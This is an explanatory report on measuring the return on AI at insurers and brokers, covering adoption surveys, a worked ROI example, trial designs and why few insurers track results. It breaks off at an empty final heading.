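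Both can be true because an agent can paste a client's policy into a chatbot and ask what it excludes, even if the agency has not bought any AI tools, trained anyone or decided which client data may be shared outside it. The owner may not know that this happens, and a firm can hardly track the return on tools it doesn't know its staff are using. The Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America, a trade association known as the Big "I", found that 56% of agencies had no written AI policy or guidance (Big "I", 2026). Some insurance company staff also use such tools. In Capgemini's research, 87% of employees used publicly available generative AI tools.

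Baluch (2026), in *Two-thirds of independent agencies plan to increase AI use this year*, gave the association's breakdown of how far agencies had got:

| Stage | Share of agencies |
|---|---|
| Not using AI | 31% |
| Just experimenting | 33% |
| Using it in limited areas | 22% |
| Embedding it in daily workflows | 8% |

If the last three rows all count as using AI, 63% of agencies use it. Leaving out the experimenters gives 30%, and a strict reading of "in production" might give 8%. All three figures come from the same answers to the same question, so much of the disagreement between the larger surveys could come from how each sponsor defined AI use.

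The two-thirds in Baluch's title is the share of agencies that plan to use more AI over the next year, and is unrelated to Moody's two-thirds. The association surveyed its member agencies by email, according to Big “I”'s *Two-Thirds of Independent Agents Plan to Increase AI Use This Year* (2026), so agencies interested in technology may have been more likely to reply. The same press release attributes agents' caution more to the consequences of mistakes with data privacy, compliance and accuracy than to the price of AI.

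The software company Vertafore got roughly similar figures, with about a third of agencies actively using AI and another third experimenting. Larger agencies were investing well ahead of smaller ones, according to IA Magazine's *Independent Agents Are Past AI Hype* (2026). Any brokers that answered Moody's survey were probably much larger than a typical independent agency, so the low figures for agencies don't contradict its finding.

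The insurance figures do fit what is known about American businesses in general. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In computing and publishing the share is above 60%. Moody's figure of two-thirds would put insurers and brokers level with the technology industry, but its respondents were probably larger than most US businesses, which are small. The share of independent agencies that have moved past experimenting, 30%, is a fairer comparison and is only slightly above the Census Bureau's quarter.

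## How could an insurer measure the return on AI?

Insurers used to ask why they should use AI and now ask how to measure its value, according to KPMG's *From experimentation to execution* (2026). The formula for return on investment (ROI) is simple:

ROI = (realised benefit − total cost) / total cost

Measuring the benefit is the hardest part, because an insurer can look up what it spent but has to estimate what it would have spent without the AI (the counterfactual).

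Suppose an insurer earns $1 billion in premium. It pays $600 million in claims, $100 million in loss adjustment expense and $280 million in other running costs, so its combined ratio is 98%. It handles 200,000 claims a year and buys a program that summarises claim files. The program costs $1.5 million a year, all included, and saves 10 minutes of an adjuster's time on each claim. The time saved is about 33,300 hours a year, worth $2 million at $60 an hour.

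The ROI is (2.0 − 1.5) / 1.5 = +33% if the insurer turns all of that time into lower spending or higher output, and (1.0 − 1.5) / 1.5 = −33% if it does so with only half. The program breaks even at 75%. The same program can therefore make or lose money, depending on how much of the time the insurer uses this way.

### Record a baseline and choose a unit

The insurer should start measuring before it switches the program on. For a summariser, it would measure the adjuster's time per claim, the days from first report to payment, the share of claims that reopen, and what it spends on its own and outside adjusters. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), written for people who evaluate public services, recommends planning the baseline early, because AI tools can go live quickly, and writing down exactly what "business as usual" consists of.

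An insurer that didn't record a baseline can reconstruct part of it later from payroll records and the date of every payment in its claims system. But the system may show only when an adjuster opened a file, not how long they spent reading it, and the insurer can't measure that time afterward.

Measurements should also be per unit of work, such as a claim, a quote or a call, because totals rise and fall with the amount of business. The unit needs a sensible end point, because if a claim that closes and reopens counts as two, careless settlement will look like higher output.

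The measured gain from AI can depend on whether an insurer tracks time per task or tasks completed per hour. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to customer support agents at a software company. The average chat became 8.5% shorter, but the number of problems agents resolved per hour rose by 15%, partly because agents could handle more chats at once. An insurer that timed only individual calls or chats could miss part of a gain like this.

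### Count all the costs

The $1.5 million in the example might consist of:

- $800,000 in usage fees, at $4 a claim
- $300,000 for integration with the claims system (a one-off $900,000, spread over three years)
- $300,000 for review, in which a quality team spends half an hour on each of 10,000 files
- $100,000 for training and monitoring

Counting only the usage fees would give an ROI of (2.0 − 0.8) / 0.8 = +150%. The calculation should also include the time adjusters spend checking summaries. If they save 13 minutes of reading but spend 3 minutes checking the summary, the net saving is 10 minutes.

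Usage fees may not stay at $4. Infosys, an IT services company that sells AI projects to insurers, warned in its 2026 insurance journal that some AI vendors are moving from a fixed price per user to charges that rise with use. If the fee in the example doubled, the total cost would be $2.3 million and the ROI would fall to −13%, even if the insurer realised all the time saved.

Compliance is another recurring cost. Infosys cites an estimate that meeting the European Union's AI Act costs €29,277 ($34,000) a year per AI system, about a quarter of it for human oversight. A company that operates only in North America wouldn't have this cost. A cost of that size would barely affect the return on the summariser, but it could wipe out the return on a small tool that one office uses.

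The ROI also depends on the period measured. If the insurer pays for the whole integration in the first year, it spends $2.1 million that year to save $2 million, an ROI of about −5%. Over three years the ROI is +33%. In a survey of businesses in general by the broker Gallagher, which Insurance Journal covered in February 2026, respondents estimated that they would need an average of 28 months to see a return on AI.

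### Estimate the counterfactual

The 10 minutes in the example is an estimate of the time saved by the program alone. Adjusters who used the program might have spent 60 minutes on the paperwork for each claim before it arrived and 45 minutes a year later. Over the same year, adjusters without the program went from 60 minutes to 55 because the insurer also introduced a better claim form. The program therefore saved 10 of the 15 minutes. Crediting it with all 15 would overstate the benefit as $3 million and the ROI as +100%.

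The return is harder to measure when an insurer uses several AI tools at once. A fraud model, a summariser and a triage tool may all work on the same claim, and if each project team reports the full improvement, the insurer will count it three times. Aviva, a British insurer, gives one savings figure for more than 80 AI models in its claims department, according to Infosys. This avoids double counting but doesn't show which models are worth keeping.

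### Check which savings were realised

If the insurer has 400 adjusters, each handles about 500 claims a year and saves about 83 hours, or roughly 20 minutes per working day. To spend less as a result, the insurer has to give each adjuster more claims, and then leave positions empty when people quit, cut overtime, or send less work to outside adjusters. All 33,300 hours would equal about 18 or 19 full-time jobs. If the insurer has only nine fewer jobs on its payroll, and nothing else has changed, it has realised about half of the saving.

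A growing insurer could realise the saving without reducing its payroll if the same 400 people handle claims that would otherwise have required new hires. It then has to show that it would have made those hires.

Infosys similarly distinguishes speed, the time spent on a task, from productivity, the output per unit of input. If an adjuster finishes a file 30% sooner but the file waits longer for a manager's signature, the number of claims settled per month may stay the same.

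Time that adjusters spend on more careful work may still be valuable, because they could catch an error in a repair bill. But the insurer should measure that value as a change in claims costs. Valuing each hour at $60 and also counting the avoided overpayments would count the same time twice.

### Too small for the combined ratio

If all the time saved turns into financial savings, the insurer in the example is $0.5 million better off, or 0.05% of its premium. Its combined ratio falls from 98% to 97.95%. If the program is paid for from the IT budget, the loss ratio falls by 0.2 points and the expense ratio rises by 0.15 points.

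Normal changes from year to year are far larger. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators, publishes half-year totals for the whole P&C industry. The ratios below come from the claims, handling costs and earned premium in NAIC's *P&C, Title, Life, and Health Industry Snapshots* (2026):

| First half of | Loss ratio | Part due to handling costs |
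|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 73.5% | 9.8% |
| 2023 | 78.6% | 10.0% |
| 2024 | 72.4% | 9.4% |
| 2025 | 70.9% | 9.1% |
| 2026 | 65.5% | 8.9% |

The smallest yearly change in the loss ratio, 1.5 points, is about 30 times the program's effect. A single insurer's results would usually vary more than the total, where good and bad luck at different companies partly cancel out.

Looking only at handling costs helps, but not enough to isolate the program's effect. The program lowers those costs by 0.2 points before counting its own cost, and they changed by about that much or more every year anyway.

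An insurer that wants to know whether a summariser saves time should time the adjusters, because the combined ratio is the wrong measure for this. The program may be useful even if its effect doesn't show up in that ratio.

### Paying less in claims

A program that helped the insurer pay 0.5% less in claims would save $3 million a year, more than the value of all the adjusters' time, and take 0.3 points off the combined ratio. Adding that $3 million to the $2 million would raise the ROI to (5.0 − 1.5) / 1.5 = +233%, so anyone defending the budget has a strong reason to include it.

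Unfortunately it is much harder to establish. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each needs about

n = 16 × s² / d²

claims, where d is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much claims vary. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the time per claim has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, detecting a difference of 10 minutes takes 16 × 40² / 10² = 256 claims in each group. The insurer handles that many in a day.

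The average claim in the example costs $3,000, so 0.5% is $15. Most claims are small and a few are very large, so the standard deviation might be $9,000. The same formula gives 16 × 9,000² / 15² = 5.76 million claims in each group. At 200,000 claims a year, the insurer would need nearly 58 years to fill both groups.

The insurer could do better by having two adjusters value each file independently, one with the program and one without. Two valuations of the same claim differ much less than valuations of different claims. If the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of $500, about 9,000 files would be enough. At half an hour each, the second valuations would cost about $270,000, which is reasonable when $3 million a year is at stake.

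The insurer also needs to know why it paid less. It may have stopped paying for repairs that never happened, or it may have underpaid valid claims because the summary left out an injury. Both look the same in the accounts, at least at first. Underpaid customers may complain, sue or leave, so the insurer should track reopened claims, disputes and renewals. But many customers don't know what their policy entitles them to, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that payments were right. A better check would be to have senior adjusters work out what the insurer owed on the files where the two valuations differ. Any part of the $3 million that was owed to customers is not a benefit of the program.

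### Random assignment

The most reliable way to estimate what would have happened without the program is to choose at random which claims it is used on. The insurer could use it on claims whose numbers end in an even digit and handle the rest as before. Hail, price rises and new claim forms would then affect both groups about equally, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the program.

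The main weakness of randomising claims is that the same adjuster handles claims with and without the program and may carry habits from one to the other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence of this among support agents who had used an AI assistant. During outages, the agents still did better than they had before they got the assistant. In a trial at an insurer, such habits would improve the results of the claims handled without the program and make its effect look smaller than it is.

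Randomising adjusters, or whole offices, mostly avoids the problem. But 400 adjusters are a much smaller sample than 200,000 claims. If a few unusually fast adjusters end up in one group, having everyone handle more claims won't correct for that. The insurer also has to keep sending both groups the same kinds of work, because managers may give the harder claims to whoever has the new tool.

The insurer should then compare everyone who received the program, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. In the support study, the agents who followed the most suggestions gained about 25%, and those who followed the fewest gained about 10%. Part of this gap could be due to differences between the people who take suggestions and those who don't, rather than to the suggestions themselves.

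A trial should also resemble normal work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) contrasts laboratory experiments, which isolate an effect well, with field experiments, which show how people behave in their actual jobs. If an insurer had twenty volunteers summarise sample files on a quiet afternoon, it could learn whether the program can save time, but not whether it does so when staff are busy, such as in the week after a hurricane.

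If everyone already has the program, the UK guidance suggests randomly choosing who gets encouragement to use it, such as extra training. The insurer would then learn the program's effect on people who use it because of the training, which is probably close to what it needs to know before paying for more training.

Random assignment is of little use without good records. The software company in the support study ran a small randomised pilot with about 50 workers before its main rollout. The researchers could identify the workers who received the assistant but had no information on the control group, so they compared the treated workers with other colleagues.

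### Staggered rollout

Insurers rarely introduce a program everywhere on the same day. If some offices get it in January and others in July, the later offices can serve as a comparison group for six months. The usual calculation, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the offices without the program from the change in the offices with it. For the adjusters in the earlier example:

effect = (45 − 60) − (55 − 60) = −10 minutes

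The two groups of offices can start at different levels, but the method works only if both would have changed by the same amount without the program. This condition is the method's main weakness, because nobody can check it directly. If managers give the program first to offices that are already improving, the estimate will include improvement that the program didn't cause. The insurer can at least check whether the two groups followed the same trend in the year before the program, or it can draw lots for the order of the rollout, which would make it a randomised trial.

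Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this method on 5,172 support agents, some of whom received the assistant earlier than others because there were few training slots. Their data show how far apart the answers can be:

- Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, and agents who never received it resolved 1.7. This makes the assistant look worth 47%.
- The agents who received it had already been resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand, so their own improvement was about 25%.
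- After adjusting for the month, the individual agent and the agent's experience, the researchers estimated a gain of 0.30 chats an hour, or 15%.

The simplest comparison gave about three times the final estimate, mainly because better agents were more likely to get the assistant. The 15% is also a rough figure. Managers chose when each agent was trained, so the researchers made another estimate based on when each agent's team started, which showed a gain of 0.55 chats an hour. One method's gain was nearly twice as large as the other's.

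A cut-off can also provide a comparison group. If an insurer uses an AI agent only on claims under $5,000, it can compare claims just below the limit with claims just above it, which should otherwise be very similar. The result applies only to claims of around $5,000, and it is unreliable if adjusters can lower an estimate from $5,050 to $4,950 to pass the claim to the agent.

### Before and after

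The cheapest method is to compare the same people before and after they received the program. Its main weakness is that it also measures the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, including what people learned. In the support study, agents who never had the assistant started at about 1.8 resolved chats an hour and reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months. An insurer that gave AI to its new adjusters and measured their work eight months later could easily find an improvement of nearly 40% that would have happened without the AI.

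The timing of a purchase can also make AI look more effective than it is. Insurers may be most willing to buy an AI claims program after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better with or without it.

A before-and-after comparison is most useful when the effect is large and quick and little else changes at the same time. If a task took 40 minutes on Friday and 5 minutes on Monday, the insurer doesn't need a control group. An insurer that has already rolled out the program to everyone can still create a control group by switching the program off for a random set of claims for a few weeks.

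### Claims that take years to settle

A software company knows within the hour whether its support agent solved a problem. An insurer may not know what a claim cost for several years. Friedland, in *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, a textbook from the Casualty Actuarial Society, follows an example of an injury claim from an accident in November 2008:

| Date | What happened | Value of the claim so far |
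|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | Insurer learns of the accident and sets a reserve | $15,000 |
| September 2009 | Adjuster raises the reserve | $32,000 |
| March 2010 | Insurer closes the claim | $26,000 |
| January 2011 | Insurer reopens it, with new legal costs | $46,000 |
| March 2012 | Insurer makes the last payment and closes it again | $49,000 |

If an AI program had helped settle this claim, an insurer evaluating the program in the spring of 2010 would have recorded a cost of $26,000, barely half of the final amount. The insurer might even have credited the program with closing the claim $6,000 below the reserve.

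Friedland notes that car claims with only property damage usually settle very quickly, while claims for catastrophic spinal injuries can take years. An insurer can therefore evaluate AI for bumper repairs within months. For serious injuries, it will probably replace the program with a newer version before it knows how well the old one worked. The UK guidance recommends recording which AI model was in use, which at least lets the insurer separate the results of different versions.

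Actuaries estimate the final cost of claims before all of them close, based on how quickly similar claims were paid in the past. An AI program can distort this estimate by speeding up settlement. Suppose that an insurer normally pays half of the final cost in the first year, so its actuaries double the first year's payments. On claims that will cost $60 million, it pays $30 million in the first year and the forecast is correct. With AI, it settles claims faster and pays $36 million in the first year. The final cost is still $60 million, but doubling gives $72 million, so the program appears to have raised claims costs by 20%.

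The study notes *Berquist-Sherman Techniques* describe a standard actuarial correction for this problem. It restates past payments as if the insurer had always closed claims at the new speed, but someone has to tell the actuaries that the speed has changed.

Changes to the reserves for old claims also count in the current year's results. Lower estimates for earlier years helped the industry's profits in the first half of 2025, according to NAIC (2025). An insurer should therefore group claims by the year of the accident when it evaluates a program. Otherwise it could credit the program with lower estimates for accidents that happened before it bought the program.

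### Prices, weather and customers

A price rise improves the loss ratio even if claims don't change. If the example insurer raises its prices by 5% and keeps all its customers, its loss ratio falls from 70% to 700 / 1,050 = 66.7%, an improvement of 3.3 points, compared with 0.05 points from the program. Similarly, the industry's handling costs rose by 0.8% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 but fell as a share of premium, because premium rose by 2.7%. Cost per claim and claims cost per insured car are safer measures because neither depends on the price of the policy.

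Weather can have an even larger effect on a property insurer, since it changes both the number and the kind of claims. After a hailstorm, adjusters may get thousands of similar roof claims and need less time for each, with or without AI. An insurer can leave catastrophe claims out of the comparison, but those may be the claims for which a fast summariser is most useful. If only some adjusters have the program, it would be better to compare their claims with other adjusters' claims from the same storm.

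Prices and weather are hard to separate even for the whole industry. AM Best put the US P&C industry's combined ratio at 93 for 2025, 3.6 points better than in 2024, according to Claims Journal's *US P/C Industry Books Best Result in a Decade* (2026). In February, AM Best (2026) had attributed the year's strong results to sustained rate increases and higher investment income. A Verisk executive said that the underwriting gain came more from unusually low catastrophe losses than from any fundamental change in risk, according to Insurance Journal's *P/C Underwriting Income Up $40B in 2025, Say Verisk and APCIA* (2026). Both explanations are probably partly right. Even after the year had ended, AM Best's estimate of the combined ratio fell by two points in five months, from 95.0 in February to 93, a change 40 times the size of the program's effect.

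A change in the mix of customers can also look like a gain. Suppose a windshield claim takes 20 minutes and an injury claim takes three hours. If a quarter of claims involve injuries, the average is 60 minutes. If the insurer then sells more policies to careful drivers and the injury share falls to a fifth, the average drops to 52 minutes, even though nobody is working faster. The insurer can avoid this problem by comparing times separately for each type of claim.

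Adjusting for changes in the mix of customers doesn't work for a pricing model. Attracting different customers is much of the model's purpose, so the adjustment would remove part of the effect the insurer wants to measure. The insurer can't easily run a randomised trial, since regulators and customers are likely to object if two identical drivers get different prices at random. It could introduce the model in some states before others and use difference-in-differences, but states differ in their weather, courts and price regulation, so the assumption of a common trend is weaker than it would be for two claims offices.

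### What a broker would measure

A broker earns its commission when the client buys or renews, so it can measure the return on AI without waiting for claims to develop. It could track revenue per employee, the share of clients who renew (retention) and the time from a client's request to confirmed cover. It can also run a randomised trial fairly easily, for example by using AI for a randomly chosen half of the renewals due in a given month.

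Revenue per employee is a poor measure when insurance prices are changing. Suppose a broker with 250 employees has $50 million in revenue, or $200,000 per employee. With AI, each employee places 4% more policies, but premiums and commissions both fall by 5%. Revenue per employee drops 1.2% to $197,600 ($200,000 × 1.04 × 0.95), even though everyone is getting more done. The number of policies placed per employee would show the gain, as long as the broker compares policies of similar complexity.

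Insurers have a similar measure, premium per employee, and it doesn't prove a return either. Lemonade, a US insurer built around AI, more than doubled its premium between late 2022 and early 2026 and cut its staff by 6%, but it was still losing money, according to Infosys.

Retention is closer to what a broker cares about. If a broker's clients bring in $50 million in revenue, keeping an extra 1% of that revenue is worth $500,000 a year, before the cost of serving them. But if a broker has 5,000 clients and a true retention rate of 90%, chance would move the observed rate by about half a point in a typical year. Clients also leave because they find a lower price or sell their business. A one-point rise in one year is therefore weak evidence that the AI improved retention.

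The broker only partly controls how long it takes to place a risk. If AI prepares a submission in one hour instead of five, but the insurer takes nine days to reply, the client will hardly notice. The broker should therefore record its own working hours separately from the number of days it takes to place the risk. It should also check a sample of the documents, because a faster comparison of quotes is no use if it is wrong. If the AI misses an exclusion for fires in the spray-painting room, the broker may find out only when the furniture maker has a fire there.

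## How many insurers track the return, and what do the others go on?

About one insurer in eight is very confident that it can measure the return on AI, though more than half track at least one figure about their AI. The rest seem to rely mostly on impressions and estimates of time saved.

### How many insurers measure it

AM Best surveyed 152 insurers and managing general agents (firms that underwrite and sell policies for an insurer, which carries the risk) in November 2025 and published the results in April 2026. According to AM Best, 41% were actively using AI across core business areas, and nearly 20% considered themselves at an advanced stage. But only 13%, or about 20 firms, were very confident that they could measure their return on AI accurately, Insurance Journal reported. With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for that 13% is about 9% to 19%.

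The other 87% can't all be guessing. They presumably include firms that are only fairly confident, and firms that measure carefully but know how easily weather and prices distort the result.

Capgemini asked about tracking itself. Among the P&C insurers it surveyed, 42% tracked no AI metrics at all. The other 58% tracked something, which could be as little as the number of employees who log in. Capgemini also asked how much AI had improved three outcomes:

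| Outcome | Under 10% | 10–30% | Over 30% | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost savings | 35% | 25% | 3% | 37% |
| Revenue growth | 44% | 6% | 0% | 50% |
| Faster time to market | 26% | 16% | 2% | 56% |

The table has no column for insurers that measured and found nothing. They presumably chose "under 10%", together with insurers that saved 9%.

The broker Gallagher got a much higher figure than AM Best, with 63% of organisations actively measuring ROI, but Gallagher (2026) surveyed more than 1,200 businesses around the world rather than insurers. This is easy to miss in Recamara's article for Insurance Business, headlined *Gallagher: AI goes mainstream, but insurers face skills, risk and coverage gaps*. Gallagher added a sample of insurance professionals this year, but the answers it published from them are about clients' losses from AI and whether insurance covered them. Technology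 and financial firms were the most likely to have a way of capturing ROI, so insurers could be above 63%, but Gallagher gave no separate figure for them.

Gallagher's question was also easier to say yes to, because a firm can measure its ROI without being very confident in the result. On average, these businesses expected to wait 28 months for a return. A firm that started in January 2026 can't check that forecast until May 2028.

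Very few insurers publish the return on their AI. Evident, a research firm, follows 30 of the largest insurers in North America and Europe. Its *AI moves into the core insurance value chain* (2026) reports that only three of them (Generali, Manulife and Intact) disclose an ROI for their AI as a whole, compared with almost 30% of the 50 banks Evident follows. Insurers probably also measure ROI less than banks do. Some may know their ROI and keep it private, but banks have similar reasons for secrecy.

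### Many more report gains

In AM Best's survey, 63% of firms reported a small improvement in workforce productivity and satisfaction, and 11% reported a significant one. For expense ratio and automation, 49% reported a small improvement and 10% a significant one. AI had much less effect on sales. Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* (2026) reports that 78% saw no impact on premium growth.

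The productivity figures cover firms that have implemented AI, but AM Best's press release doesn't give the number of these firms. If they were only the 41% with active use in core areas, there would be about 62 of them, and 46 would have reported an improvement. That is still more than twice the 20 firms that were very confident in measuring ROI.

Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, got more optimistic answers. Its *Insurance insights* (2026) covers 100 insurance respondents from a survey of 950 business leaders in February and March 2026. They were finance, technology and operations chiefs, or managers who report directly to top executives. Of these respondents, 52% said AI had increased revenue, half said it had reduced costs, and 62% said it gave them better insights for decisions. With 100 respondents, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

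The same people were much less sure of their governance, meaning the rules and checks on how the company uses AI:

- 61% said their board had set AI governance policies.
- 24% were very confident of passing an independent review of their AI controls within 90 days.
- 68% had controls, but with the evidence scattered across teams and tools.
- 44% said governance or compliance problems had contributed to an AI project failing or underperforming.

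Grant Thornton, which sells help with AI governance, goes too far in concluding that the other 76% cannot show on demand that they govern their AI adequately, since "fairly confident" is not the same as "unable". The results also cover controls, such as who approved a model and who checks its output, rather than returns. Still, a company that has to search several departments for proof that someone tested a model will probably also struggle to find out what the model cost. Tom Puthiyamadam, a managing partner at Grant Thornton, said of the full survey that many teams cannot measure AI's impact, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*.

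At most 22% of AM Best's firms saw any effect from AI on premium growth, while 52% of Grant Thornton's respondents reported revenue growth from it. Much of the difference could come from how far along the firms were in adopting AI. Across all industries, Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still piloting. If AM Best's advanced 20% reported growth at the first rate and the rest at the second, about 24% of its firms would report growth (0.2 × 58% + 0.8 × 15%), close to AM Best's result.

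In Grant Thornton's insurance sample, 62% said they were scaling AI across several functions. Even if we generously count all of them as fully integrated, the same calculation gives about 42%. That is at the edge of the margin of error around 52%, so the insurers may also have been unusually optimistic.

### What the reported gains are based on

An executive can correctly report a gain without measuring ROI, since anyone in the claims department can see when a letter takes five minutes instead of half an hour. The two sets of answers therefore don't strictly conflict, but they don't show where the reported gains come from.

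Some of the reported benefits are clearly impressions. AM Best asked about productivity and satisfaction together, so a firm whose staff simply like the new tool could truthfully report an improvement. In Capgemini's survey, 63% of insurers put a size on their cost savings but only 58% tracked any AI metric, so at least 5% gave a figure for something they don't track. (Capgemini also describes the other 42% as insurers that set no performance targets for AI, so a few of them may have done a one-off study.) Similarly, 82% of the businesses Gallagher surveyed already saw a positive effect on revenue, so at least 19% saw one without measuring ROI.

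Impressions also seem to run high. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 finance executives from all industries in late 2025. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and the number of employees. The second and third answers imply a change in revenue per worker, which should be roughly the same as the first answer:

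| Change due to AI in 2025 | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives saw it | +2.1% | +1.7% |
| Revenue | +1.0% | +0.5% |
| Number of employees | about 0% | about 0% |
| Implied revenue per worker | about +1.0% | about +0.5% |

The perceived gain was about two to three times the implied one. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably lags behind the real improvement and doesn't reflect some gains in quality. Executives may also overestimate what AI does for them. The survey can't separate these explanations, partly because the revenue figures are the executives' own estimates too.

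Insurance executives have a reason to be generous when they estimate the return on AI. In a KPMG survey, 74% said shareholders were pressing them to show an immediate return.

Estimates of time saved probably account for many of the other reported gains. That would explain why AM Best's firms saw improvements in productivity much more often than in premium growth, since saving time doesn't by itself bring in customers. Liberty Mutual, a large US insurer, reported that its approach to AI saves an average of 13,500 hours a week, according to Capgemini. That is the working time of nearly 340 full-time employees. Capgemini adds that teams can use the time to improve service, so the hours saved don't necessarily reduce costs. Eric Merville, claims director at the insurer Generali, told Capgemini that productivity metrics often fail to reflect real business constraints and opportunity costs. Time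 savings don't explain Grant Thornton's 52% well, unless insurers used the time to write more business.

Insurers may also repeat what their vendors tell them, though this is a guess, because none of these surveys asked where the reported gains came from. In AM Best's survey, 68% got at least some of their AI from third parties, and only 18% saw the risk from third-party models as a challenge. A vendor's figure can be accurate only for the customers it chose to study. The closest evidence is an anecdote from Grant Thornton about a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders). The company used AI summaries of customer calls to make its agents more productive, without checking that the summaries were accurate. An audit later found inconsistent output and weak human review.

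There is better evidence that insurers track some projects and not others. Evident (2026) found that 20 of its 30 insurers had reported results for at least one use of AI, up from 12 a year earlier, but only three publish a total. Five companies accounted for 48% of the well-documented uses. An insurer that measures three of its twenty tools could report real gains without knowing whether its AI pays off overall. Those three tools are unlikely to be typical, because managers are more willing to measure projects that seem to be going well.

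Evident's records also make the revenue claims harder to believe. The 30 insurers announced 27 new uses of AI in the first quarter of 2026. About five came with a result. Four of those results were productivity gains, and none was an increase in revenue. New systems may need longer to affect sales, but Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Insurance* had already found that insurers publicly report revenue less often than any other result. Companies like to announce extra revenue, so if half of all insurers had good evidence that AI was producing it, more would probably have said so.

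### Why insurers don't track it

The simplest reason insurers don't track the return is that nobody recorded a baseline. The team that introduces a program has a deadline, and spending a month timing adjusters' work first delays the launch. The baseline helps whoever has to defend the budget two years later, who is often someone else. Only 24% of insurers outside Capgemini's top tenth systematically track their AI experiments.

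Departments also share the costs. Suppose an insurer pays $3 million a year for an AI platform that claims, underwriting and customer service all use, and the platform saves the claims department $1.2 million. If finance divides the bill by headcount and claims has half the staff, claims pays $1.5 million and its ROI is −20%. If finance divides the bill by usage and claims accounts for 30%, claims pays $0.9 million and its ROI is +33%. The heads of claims and underwriting will each prefer the method that charges their own department less. Leaving the bill in the IT budget avoids the argument, but then no department can calculate its ROI.

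An insurer that agreed on a method might still struggle to get the data. The vendor may bill by the document, while the claims system records claims and payroll records hours by department. Someone has to match these records to get a cost per claim. In AM Best's survey, 45% of firms named data readiness as a challenge in deploying AI, making it the most common answer. They meant the data that AI needs to work, but much of the data an insurer would need to evaluate AI is in the same systems, which are old and disconnected.

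Often nobody is responsible for the result. IT buys the program, the claims department uses it, and finance sees only the total. In Capgemini's survey, 55% of insurers named unclear ownership of AI projects as a barrier, and 55% named the lack of a clear ROI. Unclear ownership may partly explain the unclear ROI, which is unlikely to become clear if nobody is assigned to calculate it. The project's sponsor is the obvious person to do so, but also has the most to lose from a bad result. Merville's solution is to put AI experts in the business units and make those units accountable.

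Finally, some companies see AI spending as necessary to stay in business. In the KPMG survey, 84% of insurance executives thought AI could give them a competitive edge. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), which covers businesses in general, found that 67% would keep up their AI spending even in a recession. Among AM Best's firms, 66% plan to spend more on AI within two years.

This attitude can be reasonable. If rival insurers start quoting within an hour, an insurer that takes three days might see its premium fall from $1 billion to $980 million. If it spent on AI to keep up, its premium would stay at $1 billion, and its accounts would show a cost and no growth. The spending would have saved $20 million of premium, but the insurer would see that only by comparing the result with what it would have lost. But the same argument can justify any AI purchase, including those that brokers and customers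 never notice.

Capgemini cites a Forrester survey in which 47% of AI decision-makers in financial services said their organisation required a positive return within a year. Gallagher's businesses expected to wait 28 months, so some of the firms with a one-year limit will probably either cancel projects early or conclude wrongly that they have made a return.

### When measuring can wait

Jason Hopper, an analyst at AM Best, defended insurers that don't have an ROI yet. He said that AI is still relatively new, so the return would be hard to measure, and that the cost benefits will probably take years to appear. This is a good argument for AI agents that an insurer introduced last spring, but insurers should have records on fraud and pricing models that have been running for ten years.

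Early results can also mislead. *AI Spillover is Different*, a 2025 paper on how AI spreads between firms, describes the "productivity J-curve", in which a firm that adopts AI becomes less efficient for a while and gains only after reorganising its work. Adjusters learning a new program may take longer over each claim in the first three months. An insurer that measured only those months could cancel a program that would have paid off in the second year, but a program that will never work looks the same at that stage. The insurer can deal with this by deciding in advance when it will judge the program and what result would make it stop.

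Another defence is that the usual metrics miss much of what AI does, such as improving the quality of work or reducing mental strain. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that adopting AI doesn't guarantee higher productivity, replies that an organisation without the right people won't benefit, whatever metrics it uses. If the usual metrics do miss these effects, insurers have a reason to measure them too, which they can do by rechecking a sample of files for quality and asking staff about strain.

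The best argument for not measuring the return is that measuring can cost more than the answer is worth. Suppose a proper trial costs $100,000, and the insurer thinks there is a 30% chance that the claim summariser, which costs $1.5 million a year, is losing $500,000 a year. A trial that revealed the loss would let the insurer cancel the program, so the trial is worth 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000 in the first year alone. For a letter-drafting tool that costs $40,000 a year, even a 30% chance that the tool is useless makes a trial worth only $12,000 a year. The insurer would do better to ask the tool's users whether they want to keep it.

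Many companies spend too little on AI to need a careful measurement of the return. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $300,000. A small brokerage with a few subscriptions doesn't need a control group. Big insurers have less and less reason to go without one, because BCG's *The AI-First Property and Casualty Insurer* forecasts that P&C insurers' spending on AI will triple as a share of revenue in 2026.

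The calculation also assumes that the insurer would act on the trial's result. If it would keep the summariser regardless, the $100,000 buys very little. But even an insurer that treats AI in general as a necessity could use a trial to choose between two summarisers or to decide whether to extend one to another 400 adjusters.

None of this is a good reason to skip the baseline. Timing a few hundred claims before the launch costs a few thousand dollars, and the insurer can keep the figures until it needs them.

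## What gains have been measured?

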